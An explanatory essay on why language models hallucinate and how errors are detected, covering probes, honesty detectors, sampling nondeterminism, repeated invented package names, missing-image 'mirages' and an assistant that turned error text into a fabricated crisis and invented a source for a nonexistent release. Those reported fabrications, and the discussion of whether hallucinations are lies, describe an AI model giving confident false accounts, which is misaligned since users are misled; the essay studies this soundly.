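To predict errors without identifying particular neurons, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether the model's answer is wrong. They usually measure the probe's performance by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

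*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports scores above 0.85 for simple probes that flag invented names, citations and similar details in long answers. More elaborate probes scored above 0.89 on long answers and above 0.96 on short ones. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar scores for simple probes on another model, about 0.89 and 0.90.

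Even the better probes make many mistakes. If they wrongly flag 10% of the genuine details in long answers, they catch about two-thirds of the invented ones. Suppose an answer contains 1,000 details and 50 are invented. A probe would catch about 33 of the 50, but it would also flag 95 genuine ones.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.95 for detecting wrong solutions to mathematics problems by Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. The model's own confidence ratings barely separated right solutions from wrong ones, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. Activations from the first step of the reasoning gave an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier given only the words of that step reached 0.59. However, that classifier used word frequencies, and a competent mathematician might have noticed more.

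A probe might also succeed by detecting hard problems instead of wrong solutions. To check this, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The wrong ones received higher error scores in three of the four models, but the difference was small in the fourth.

They then tried to use the signal to improve the answers, and failed in four ways:

- Adjusting the activations away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and strong adjustment made the smaller model worse.
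- Using the probe to pick the best of 12 solutions gave Qwen2.5-3B an accuracy of 62%, against 75% for choosing the most common answer.
- Asking the model to try again whenever the probe suspected an error didn't help.
- Blending in activations from a correct solution reduced the same model's accuracy from 65% to zero, because its output became incoherent.

Yuan and colleagues compare the probe to a thermometer, which can detect a fever but can't cure it. The last experiment is weak evidence for this, since such a crude change might disrupt any computation, but the other three are more persuasive. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports a similar result in Qwen3.6-27B. A single feature distinguished known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81, but changing it had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge.

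Probes also lose accuracy when the subject changes. Cavus and colleagues trained one on each of three sets of questions and tested it on all three:

| Trained on | Tested on trivia | Tested on biomedicine | Tested on web questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trivia** | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| **Biomedicine** | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| **Web questions** | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The probe trained on biomedicine is the best in its own subject and the worst elsewhere. Its AUROC of 0.65 on web questions is above chance, but it did no better than chance when it had to classify answers as simply right or wrong. Longer reasoning can also make probes less accurate. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts success before a model starts its answer, reports an AUROC of only 0.64 for simple probes when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length. A more flexible probe recovered some of the signal and reached 0.76.

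It isn't clear that any of these probes detects truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier "truth" probes failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated sentences. A probe that detects truth should classify "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is not in France" as false, but one that detects familiar combinations of words might classify both as true.

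In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divide hallucinations into those with no basis in what the model has learned and those that come from a strong but misleading association. They argue that the second kind closely resembles correct recall inside the model, because both depend on strong statistical links in the weights. If so, internal activity would mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

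Whether true and false answers come from the same process may depend on the kind of error. When a model makes up a birthday for an obscure person, its internal activity may contain traces that a probe can detect. But if most of the training text repeats the same mistake about a famous person, the model could recall that mistake just as it recalls a fact, and its activity might not reveal the error.

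### Whether hallucinations look like lies

A more dramatic claim is that models lie when they hallucinate. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Scott Alexander writes that researchers who observe a model hallucinating see features related to deception become active. His earlier article, *The Road To Honest AI*, identifies the research behind this and states the claim more strongly: "whenever they 'hallucinate', the internal pattern representing honesty goes down."

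In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and a large team instructed a model to be honest or dishonest and found a pattern of activity that distinguished the two conditions more than 90% of the time. They built a lie detector by measuring how far this "honesty" pattern fell at each token. They write that it can identify deliberate falsehoods, hallucinations and misleading statements.

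The team supports the part about hallucinations with examples. Their discussion of the detector doesn't say how many hallucinations it catches or how often it reacts to true statements, so it doesn't justify the word "whenever". They also found that the detector reacted when the model merely discussed the consequences of lying, and left a full evaluation to later research.

In one of the researchers' own examples, the model truthfully reported a grade of D−, but the detector still gave a slight signal of dishonesty. At that token, the model had assigned a probability of 39.8% to D and 37.3% to C. The researchers took this as a sign of potential dishonesty, but it could also be a sign of uncertainty. If the detector responds partly to uncertainty, it would react to many hallucinations even when the model isn't being deceptive.

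Alexander used to call hallucinations lies, but now describes them as a model's best guesses when it has no better answer. This description fits the evidence better, because a lie requires the speaker to believe something else, and a model that has never encountered a person's birthday has no correct date to hide.

### Whether a learned mechanism can malfunction

As Anthropic emphasises, models like Claude learn their own strategies during training, so nobody designed the features that control refusal, at least in the usual sense. Lindsey and colleagues nevertheless describe these features as "designed to prevent the model from hallucinating", and Anthropic's word "misfire" similarly suggests that a part of Claude broke down.

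Something can malfunction without having a written specification. A doctor can say that a heart isn't working properly because everyone agrees on what hearts do. Anthropic trained Claude to avoid guessing when it acts as an assistant, and that training presumably explains why the "can't answer" features affect its replies. When a familiar name switches those features off and the model doesn't know the answer, the mechanism has failed to prevent guessing, which was the purpose of the training.

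A sceptic can reply that whether the features malfunctioned depends on what the researchers named them. The researchers chose labels such as "known answer" by looking at the text that activates each feature. If they had chosen "familiar name", the same features would count as having worked correctly on the question about Karpathy, because his name is familiar. No document states what the features are supposed to do, so "malfunction" might mean only that people disliked the result.

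The sceptic is right about the labels, but the misfire account also makes testable predictions. Hallucinations should be common for people whose names are well known but whose details aren't, and weakening the "known" features should bring back the refusal. The second prediction held for Karpathy, in an experiment that someone who said only that the output was unwanted would have had no reason to try.

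The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues doesn't depend on a written specification either. In its terms, the activity of the "known answer" features during the question about Karpathy is a good candidate for the error that led to the false title. It is a more specific candidate than the final probabilities because it helps explain why an answer was more probable than a refusal.

None of this applies to "Pickleball", because the model was only continuing a text and no mechanism for declining was supposed to intervene. It also doesn't easily apply to an assistant that repeats a common mistake, because the model has learned an answer, and that answer overrides the refusal just as a true one would.

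DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Adam Kalai could be the same kind of error as either "Pickleball" or the Karpathy paper. Kalai is a published researcher, so his name may have been familiar enough to suppress a refusal even though his birthday was not. But Lindsey and colleagues studied a different company's model, and DeepSeek-V3 may have no comparable mechanism. To find out, a researcher would have to look for one and test whether changing it made the model decline to answer.

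## What it means to be wrong every time

The argument's third premise is that a model can produce false output every time someone asks. "Every time" could mean at least three things:

1. The same question gets the same false answer on every run.
2. The same question gets a false answer on every run, but the answer changes.
3. Every output is a hallucination, including the true ones.

The first reading fits a model that names the same non-existent software package whenever it is asked a particular programming question. The second fits DeepSeek-V3, which gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. The third is a strong version of Karpathy's remark that language models are "dream machines".

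The premise that a model is wrong every time is needed only to rule out a temporary disturbance as the cause. For that, it is enough that the model answers some questions falsely on every run, even if the false answer changes. Calling every output a hallucination would weaken the argument, because the word would then cover true answers too and couldn't name a kind of failure.

Showing that a model always gets a question wrong takes more runs than people usually try. A model that answers the question correctly half the time has a one in eight chance of giving three wrong answers in a row, and a one in 1,024 chance of giving ten.

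### How token choice affects repetition

Because a model's weights are fixed, always taking the most probable token should produce the same answer each time, true or false.

A setting called temperature controls how much sampled answers vary. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the textbook example, "all" is 1.33 times as likely as "the" after "So long and thanks for". The ratio rises to 1.78 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 1.15 at 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so engineers call always choosing that token "temperature 0".

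A sampled answer can still repeat. If one false answer has probability p, the chance of getting it ten times in ten runs is p^10. That is about 90% when p is 0.99, 35% when p is 0.9 and 0.1% when p is 0.5. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates will be wrong in all ten runs about 97% of the time, but will almost never give the same date ten times.

Always choosing the most probable token removes the variation between runs but not the falsehoods. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested this on eight models, some of them very small. With ordinary sampling, 24.7% of the Python packages that the models named did not exist. With the most probable token, the figure was 19.3% in every run. Supplying the models with retrieved information lowered it to 11.5%, a larger reduction than the change in token selection produced.

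### Why identical requests still diverge

On real servers, the same prompt can produce different text even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that a common explanation, that graphics chips do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. When the lab's researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the results were identical to the last bit.

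Researchers traced the variation to rounding and server load. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 because rounding drops the 0.1 from the first sum, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software groups its additions. A user who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on how many other people are using the server.

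These differences are usually too small to matter. But if two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

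Both continuations are true, since Queens is part of New York City. So the first divergence had nothing to do with hallucination.

The researchers then rewrote the relevant operations so that the additions for each request always happened in the same order, whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 texts were now identical. The change slowed the software. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another widely used program for running models adopted the same approach within weeks.

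The fix makes an answer repeatable without making it any more likely to be true. If the most probable birthplace had been Boston, the repaired server would have answered Boston 1,000 times. Nothing had broken before the repair either, because a server that receives exactly the same set of requests from all its users gives exactly the same outputs. Thinking Machines Lab still treats the variation as a problem worth solving, and rejects the excuse that language models are "probabilistic" anyway.

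### Invented packages that come back

The best-known evidence on repetition is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), a study presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. The researchers gave programming tasks to 16 models and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 19.7% of those cases the package did not exist. They invented 205,474 different package names.

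To find out whether these were random slips, the researchers took 500 prompts that had already produced an invented Python package and ran each one ten more times. They used four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B. Their percentages imply roughly this distribution:

| How often the original invented name returned in ten runs | Share of names |
|---|---|
| Never | 39% |
| Once | About 3% |
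| Two to nine times | About 15% |
| Every time | 43% |

Most names returned either on almost every run or on almost none. If each name had a 50% chance of returning on each run, about 98% of them would have returned between two and eight times. The prompt made some names almost certain to appear, while others appeared nearly by chance.

The researchers counted only the return of the original name, so a model in the 39% group may have answered correctly on the later runs or invented a different package each time. The 43% comes from prompts that had all produced an invention before. A name that a model gives nearly every time is more likely to turn up in the first round than one it gives rarely, so the sample will contain more than its share of persistent names.

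In *Package Hallucinations* (2025), a shorter article about the study, the same researchers call hallucination a structural consequence of how language models operate, not simply a bug, and attribute it to the models' probabilistic, non-deterministic nature. But their own results make randomness a poor explanation, at least for the 43%. The 2026 comparison of token choices supports this, since the models kept inventing packages even with the randomness removed.

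All four models in the repetition test are old. Spracklen and colleagues chose most of their models from a ranking dated January 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reused their prompts on five newer models in April 2026, but it ran each prompt only once per model, so it can't show whether the 43% figure still holds.

It did find that all five models, from four different companies, invented the same 104 package names at least once. More than half of those names differ from a real package's name by one character. The study suggests that tutorials and forum posts refer to packages by informal names, and that models from different companies learn the same wrong name from the same pages. In the 2024 study, by contrast, 81% of the invented names came from only one model.

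An invented package name that recurs is more useful to an attacker than one that appears once, because the attacker can publish a malicious package under that name and wait for programmers to install it. About six months later, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names in the 2026 study, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

The settings that control token choice also had little effect on the share of invented packages in Rust. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, on 2,794 Rust tasks, and the share barely changed with those settings. They also found four recurring patterns among the invented packages, which they attribute to structured confusions. Such patterns are hard to explain as noise, although a steady overall rate doesn't prove that the same names recur.

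### Comparing the meanings of several answers

If a false answer varies from run to run, the variation can reveal it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a method that doesn't require anyone to know the right answer:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with sampling.
2. Group together the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong in one group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together.
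3. Measure how widely the answers spread across the groups.

The measure is entropy, which in its simplest version is

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and Σ means adding up over all the groups. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the result is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

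In one of their examples, a model answered the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes with the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes with the incorrect G12D.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy computed from the exact wording reached only 0.69, because it counts rephrasing as uncertainty. Deciding which answers mean the same thing is still difficult. When a model gave the start date of a television service as "1 October 1998" in some runs and "1998" in others, the method grouped these separately and flagged a correct answer.

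The method can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0, as do ten identical right ones. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They exclude consistent errors learned from bad training data and systematic failures of reasoning, and argue that grouping all of these together as hallucination is unhelpful.

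Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this limitation matters. They asked each question once at temperature 0 and 15 times with sampling, and called a wrong answer "self-consistent" if all 16 responses meant the same thing. They then tested several detectors on four models and two sets of questions. These are the ranges of AUROC for three of the detectors:

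| Detector | Wrong answers that vary | Wrong answers that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| A probe of the model's own activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| A probe that also uses a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy did worse than chance in most of the tests on repeated errors. These errors by definition don't vary, while right answers sometimes vary a little, so the method can rate right answers as more likely to be wrong.

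Kalai and colleagues' remedy, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree, must have the same weakness. It helped the models they tested, presumably because many of those models' errors varied from one answer to the next.

Larger models may benefit less. Tan and colleagues compared models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. In the larger models, varying errors were much rarer, while repeated errors were about as common or slightly more so. If that trend continued in today's much stronger models, repeated errors would make up a growing share of the remaining errors. However, the largest models in the comparison date from 2024, and the sampling temperature was only 0.5, which makes repetition more likely.

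A second model can help because different models often repeat different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer on every run, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of those questions. But the 104 shared package names show that models can also make the same mistakes, so relying too heavily on a second model is risky.

### Confident answers from models that know better

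A model may repeat a falsehood because it learned it. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for a stranger case, in which a model can answer a question correctly but still gives a false answer with high certainty.

The researchers selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, once by always choosing the most probable token and five times by sampling. Then they put irrelevant text in front of each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a big school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a hard test, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes. With this text added, the model got some of the questions wrong.

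The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most probable token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still fell on the "certain" side of the threshold.

They also checked whether the confident errors were just noise. For one version of Mistral-7B, 36% of the questions that produced a confident error with at least one of the two introductions did so with both. Randomly chosen sets of that model's hallucinations overlapped by only 8%.

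The Alice and Bob version says that Bob, who answers the questions, is the less clever student, needs only half marks to pass and should guess instead of leaving a blank. A model that continues this text faithfully might reasonably make him get some answers wrong. The child's request has no such hint, but it also produced confident errors. All the models were fairly small, with at most 27 billion weights, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants.

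A person would consider the child's question and the plain quiz question the same, but their wording differs, so the model computes different probabilities for each. It can be right every time with one wording and wrong with another. A claim that a model is always wrong about something therefore needs to specify the exact prompt.

They also don't fit the account of hallucination as a guess about a missing fact, because the information was in the weights and the model failed to use it. Spracklen and colleagues found something similar when they asked models whether packages were real. Three of the four models correctly distinguished real packages from ones they had invented more than 75% of the time, so a model may recommend a package and then, when asked separately, classify it as non-existent.

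*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* suggests that hallucinations differ from ordinary mistakes in being confident but unfounded. "Confident" could refer to tone or to probability. A definition based on tone covers most hallucinations, since a model can state a random date as firmly as a famous one, but one based on probability excludes every falsehood that semantic entropy is good at detecting.

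### Bugs that recur and bugs that vanish

Programmers have long used joking names to distinguish bugs by how reliably they recur. A "bohrbug", named after Niels Bohr's orderly model of the atom, appears every time under the same conditions. A "heisenbug", named after the physicist Werner Heisenberg, seems to disappear or change when someone tries to study it. The term "heisenbug" dates from 1983 or earlier.

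A heisenbug often depends on timing. Suppose two parts of a banking program each read an account's balance, add a deposit and save the result. If both read the balance before either saves, one deposit disappears. A programmer who runs the program one step at a time may never see this happen, because the first part always finishes before the second begins.

Hallucinations and ordinary bugs can recur in the same ways:

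| Pattern | Ordinary computing | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong result every time | A flawed Pentium divides one of the affected pairs of numbers | A model names the same invented package in ten runs out of ten |
| A different wrong result each time | A program displays a value that it never set, and shows whatever was in memory | DeepSeek-V3 gives three wrong birthdays |
| A wrong result on some runs only | The banking program loses a deposit | A model sometimes gives the wrong target for sotorasib |

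Repeatability alone therefore can't separate hallucinations from bugs.

Some hallucinations behave like heisenbugs. If a user reports a false answer from a busy server, an engineer who tries the prompt on a quiet test machine changes the batch size, which may change the answer. Unlike the bank's programmer, though, the engineer can reproduce the original answer exactly with software like Thinking Machines Lab's and a record of the random numbers used in sampling.

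Knowing whether an error repeats is more useful for choosing a remedy. Running the banking program again may give the right balance, and asking a model again may expose a date it made up on the spot. Trying again doesn't help with the Pentium's missing table entries or with a made-up package name that a model gives ten times out of ten. In those cases, someone has to check the result against a source other than the chip or model that produced it.

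## Why a crash announces itself and a coherent falsehood does not

The argument's fourth premise is that a hallucination is coherent, so nothing in it shows that it is wrong. A crash is usually easy to detect, because programming languages, operating systems and server software all have mechanisms for reporting crashes. If a script asks DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and receives "03-07", none of the four most common of these mechanisms would flag the answer.

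| Mechanism | What it responds to | What happens with "03-07" |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | An operation the program can't complete, such as dividing by zero | Nothing, because every calculation finishes |
| Exit code, a number a program passes to the operating system when it ends | By convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure | The script ends with 0 |
| Watchdog timer, a countdown that a working program keeps restarting | A program that gets stuck and lets the countdown run out | Nothing, because tokens keep arriving on time |
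| Log, a running record of events | Whatever events the programmers chose to record | An ordinary entry for a completed request |

These crash signals all depend on how the program runs, and it runs normally whether the birthday it gives is right or wrong. A programmer could have the program check the answer itself and raise an exception for dates that don't exist. That check would reject "45-13" but accept "03-07" even if it were the wrong birthday, because it is a valid date. A developer could also watch the model's activations for signs of uncertainty, but those signs only indicate how likely an error is.

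### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is right. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) explains that many systems have no low-effort oracle. People can check their output only by repeating the work by hand or judging what the output means.

A tester can usually detect a crash without knowing the correct output. For example, a tester can feed a weather program millions of random inputs, a technique known as fuzzing, and count the crashes without knowing anything about the weather. To count the wrong forecasts, the tester would need to know what the weather turned out to be.

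People who ask a chatbot for a birthday presumably don't know it, so they can't easily check the answer. For some tasks, checking is much easier than answering. Anyone who doubts a Pentium's division can multiply the result by the divisor and see whether the original number comes back. But no calculation can confirm a birthday. Checking it means looking it up, which would have answered the original question without the chatbot.

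Testers who don't have the right answer sometimes check how several answers relate to each other. For example, doubling a circle's radius should quadruple its area. The calculator with π typed as 3.15 passes this test, because it gives 315 for a radius of 10 and 1,260 for a radius of 20. DeepSeek's three birthdays fail a similar test because they disagree, but a model that answered "03-07" every time would pass.

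Text can also hide a bug in the program that produced it. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* deals with collections of deliberately wrong answers, which researchers use to test models that grade other models. If a language model writes the wrong answers and a bug cuts some of them short, someone has to read any answer that looks odd to decide whether it is a complete falsehood or was cut off. If researchers instead make the wrong answers by altering right ones in a fixed way, a program can check them by comparing the two texts.

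### Models that describe images they never received

The contrast with a crash is clearest when the input is missing. A Python program that tries to open a missing X-ray file raises a FileNotFoundError. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, typically converts both into one sequence and continues it. Without the image, the sequence is shorter but still valid, so the model can still continue it.

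In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models answer as if they had seen an image that was never provided. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them without any images. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The researchers counted a reply that did neither as a "mirage".

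The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models was between 90% and 100%.

The replies were detailed. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and the number of people in a crowd as exactly 98. When the researchers asked which tissue a slide showed, without providing a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Either answer would have looked normal if there had been a slide.

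In a second experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each. The prompt said that one image was attached, but none was. The most common responses included "normal" and no diagnosis at all, but diseases together outnumbered them. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could therefore receive a diagnosis of skin cancer.

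These tests are harsh in some ways. Every question presupposes an image, and any reply that neither mentions the missing image nor expresses doubt counts as a failure, even if it describes nothing. In ordinary chat apps, the models noticed missing images more often, although adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt largely removed that advantage. The models also date from 2025. But the situation is realistic, because a failed upload can easily produce a prompt that presupposes an image.

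A model can answer questions about an image correctly without having seen it. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six standard tests of visual understanding without the images, and the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. They then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions from the same collection, apparently by exploiting patterns in the wording. Using the answer key as a test oracle could not show that the model had never seen an X-ray.

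Partly for this reason, the researchers distinguish hallucinations, in which a model fills in unsupported details within a genuine task, from mirages, in which it invents the input itself. Under the wider definition of hallucination as output that is "false or has no support", a mirage is also a hallucination, even if its answer happens to be right.

An ordinary line of code could count the attachments and stop the request if there were none. The failure would then be as visible as a missing-file error in Python. Counting attachments wouldn't catch a blank image or another patient's scan, so researchers have tried more elaborate checks. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) puts a separate detector in front of the model. The detector classifies each image as related to the question, unrelated or blank, and the system answers only if the image is related.

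*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trains the model itself. When given an unsuitable image, a range of open models answered as if it supported the question 45% to 88% of the time before this training, and about 3% to 18% of the time afterwards. The remaining errors were rarest with blank images, which are the easiest to detect without understanding the question, and most common with wrong images from the same subject area.

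If an image is present, the reply alone doesn't show whether the model used it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares each model's answers with and without the image, which a user who sees only one answer can't do.

### Silent failures in a working assistant

Missing images are only one kind of bad input that ordinary software can give a model. *When Errors Become Narratives* examines others in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner messages over WhatsApp and Discord. Wei Wu, the owner, documented 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which something failed while the automatic indicators stayed green. Wu sorted them into five classes:

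| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the operating system | 1, plus six smaller events | An invalid character stopped a monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong assumptions about the setup | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without it for five days |
| Errors that software hid or stripped of their cause | 5 | A digest failed two days running, and the alert left out the reason, an exhausted quota |
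| Fabrication | 4 | The assistant reported a crisis that had not happened |
| Skipped steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days |

The silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the backup case, the operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that looked normal.

The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks, but about 70% of the failures came to light when a person noticed something odd in the assistant's output. The tests caught almost none of them, partly because the study excluded failures that a test caught at once. A later review of 15 incidents found that the existing checks would not have fully prevented any of them. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13.

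Fabrication accounts for only four of the 22 incidents, and the failure that went unnoticed longest involved a backup. Even a complete stoppage can go unreported if its alarms don't reach anyone. When the assistant's gateway, the program that carries its messages, went down, three separate alarms failed. One went through a quiet-hours filter that suppressed even emergency messages.

The invented crisis began with a real exception:

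1. A malformed character in text from the web caused an exception while a program was writing a request to a language model. The request went out incomplete, and the receiving software rejected it with an error message.
2. A logging function wrote the error message to the channel that another script used for data.
3. The script saved the message as if it were material from the owner's notes.
4. A model that was supposed to find themes across the notes wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models.)
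5. The system sent the analysis to the owner as a routine digest.

The most important repair was one redirection operator, which sent diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

In another incident, the software stored an automatic alert in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. Thirty-six minutes later, the owner asked an unrelated question, and the model replied with instructions to give a background program full access to the computer's disk. In a third, the model received a list of research papers and concluded that the owner's project had released a new version. It announced the release and invented a source for it.

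No model wrote the text in the fourth fabrication, so it doesn't quite fit Wu's verdict that in all four the model behaved as it was trained to, given polluted input. A request to a model failed, and an ordinary text filter then sent leftover headings as if they were a weekly review, while a status file recorded that the model had succeeded. Wu describes this as a hallucination implemented in ordinary code, and it is good evidence that software can produce plausible nonsense without a language model.

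An engineer could trace the invented crisis to the exact line at fault in the surrounding software. Without the misdirected error message, the model would not have had those errors to write about. The invented release is different, because the papers in the list were real. The software had failed to label where they came from, but the model drew a conclusion that the papers didn't support.

A model can also behave as trained without behaving as it should. A person who received a folder of error messages instead of notes would probably mention it. The 2004 taxonomy lets an investigator attribute a failure to more than one fault, so both the misdirected message and the model's readiness to turn it into a story could qualify. Fixing either one might have prevented the failure.

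In the invented crisis, the system detected an error but lost the warning, which better error handling could have preserved. No part of the system is known to have detected an error in the case of DeepSeek's birthdays, so there may have been no warning to preserve.

Wu classified the incidents with help from Claude, which also helped build the system and write the paper. The study includes only failures that somebody eventually noticed, so it may omit those that went undetected longest. The 70% figure may reflect an unusually attentive owner.

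### Code that fails when it runs

Computer code is a partial exception to the fourth premise, because running it exposes invented functions. Willison (2025) wrote *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* for programmers who had lost confidence in language models after seeing such functions. Willison considered them a minor obstacle, since the programmer can fix the code or paste the error message back into the model. Some coding assistants run their own code, detect the error and correct it without help.

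Willison was more worried about code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. Such code often has sensible names and convincing comments, which can make a reviewer less careful, as fluent prose can. Willison advised running the program by hand to check that it works, because neither careful reading nor automated tests can prove that it does.

Krycho's *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly* accepts Willison's ranking but draws the opposite lesson from it. Krycho argues that a model that gets something as basic as a function's existence wrong will certainly get subtler things wrong too. An invented function should therefore make programmers lose confidence in the model, and Krycho thinks they can use these tools well only after that happens.

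The two positions are compatible. Willison describes how much harm an invented function does, and Krycho describes what it suggests about the rest of the code. "Certainly" is too strong, since a model could be bad at remembering function names and good at logic, but a visible mistake is still a reasonable cause for suspicion. But coding assistants that correct their own errors remove the invented functions before the programmer sees them, so the programmer loses the warning, while mistakes that cause no error message may remain.

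Running code does not always reveal that a model has invented a function or package. In Python, a call to an invented function causes an error only when the program reaches that line, which may run only in rare cases. If an attacker has published a malicious package under a name the model invented, the installer will find the package and report success.

Automated tests can catch more, but somebody has to know the right result. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) discusses evidence that tests written by language models tend to capture what a program does instead of what its programmers intended. A model given the calculator with the wrong π might write a test that expects 315 for a radius of 10, and the calculator would pass it.

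*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, found that 60 discussed hallucination and 44 had observed it in their own results. Hallucination here means a test that expects behaviour the program doesn't have. The leading remedy was to run each proposed test and discard any that didn't compile or that rejected behaviour known to be correct. This works only if that behaviour really is correct. If a tester assumed the calculator was right, the filter would discard a test that expected 314.16 and keep one that expected 315.

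### Where an outside check exists

If a model invents a function, running the code produces an error because the interpreter looks up the name in its own list of functions, which doesn't depend on the model. People can catch other falsehoods in the same way, by comparing them with a source that the model didn't write.

| Claim | Outside check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A function exists | Run the code | A line that the program rarely reaches |
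| A software package exists | Search the package index | A malicious package under the invented name |
| A court case or article exists | Search a legal database or library catalogue | A real source that doesn't support the claim |
| A public figure was born on a certain date | Consult a reliable biography | A mistake in the biography |
| Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich last Tuesday | Usually none | Everything |

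The last row covers many claims, because people never write most facts down. Other claims can't be checked mechanically even when all the evidence is available. For example, someone has to read a report and use judgment to decide whether a summary leaves out the report's most important point.

The check also has to be independent of the model. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers submitted a document that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* records that when the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers at first stood by them and supplied copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for failing to correct the record promptly.

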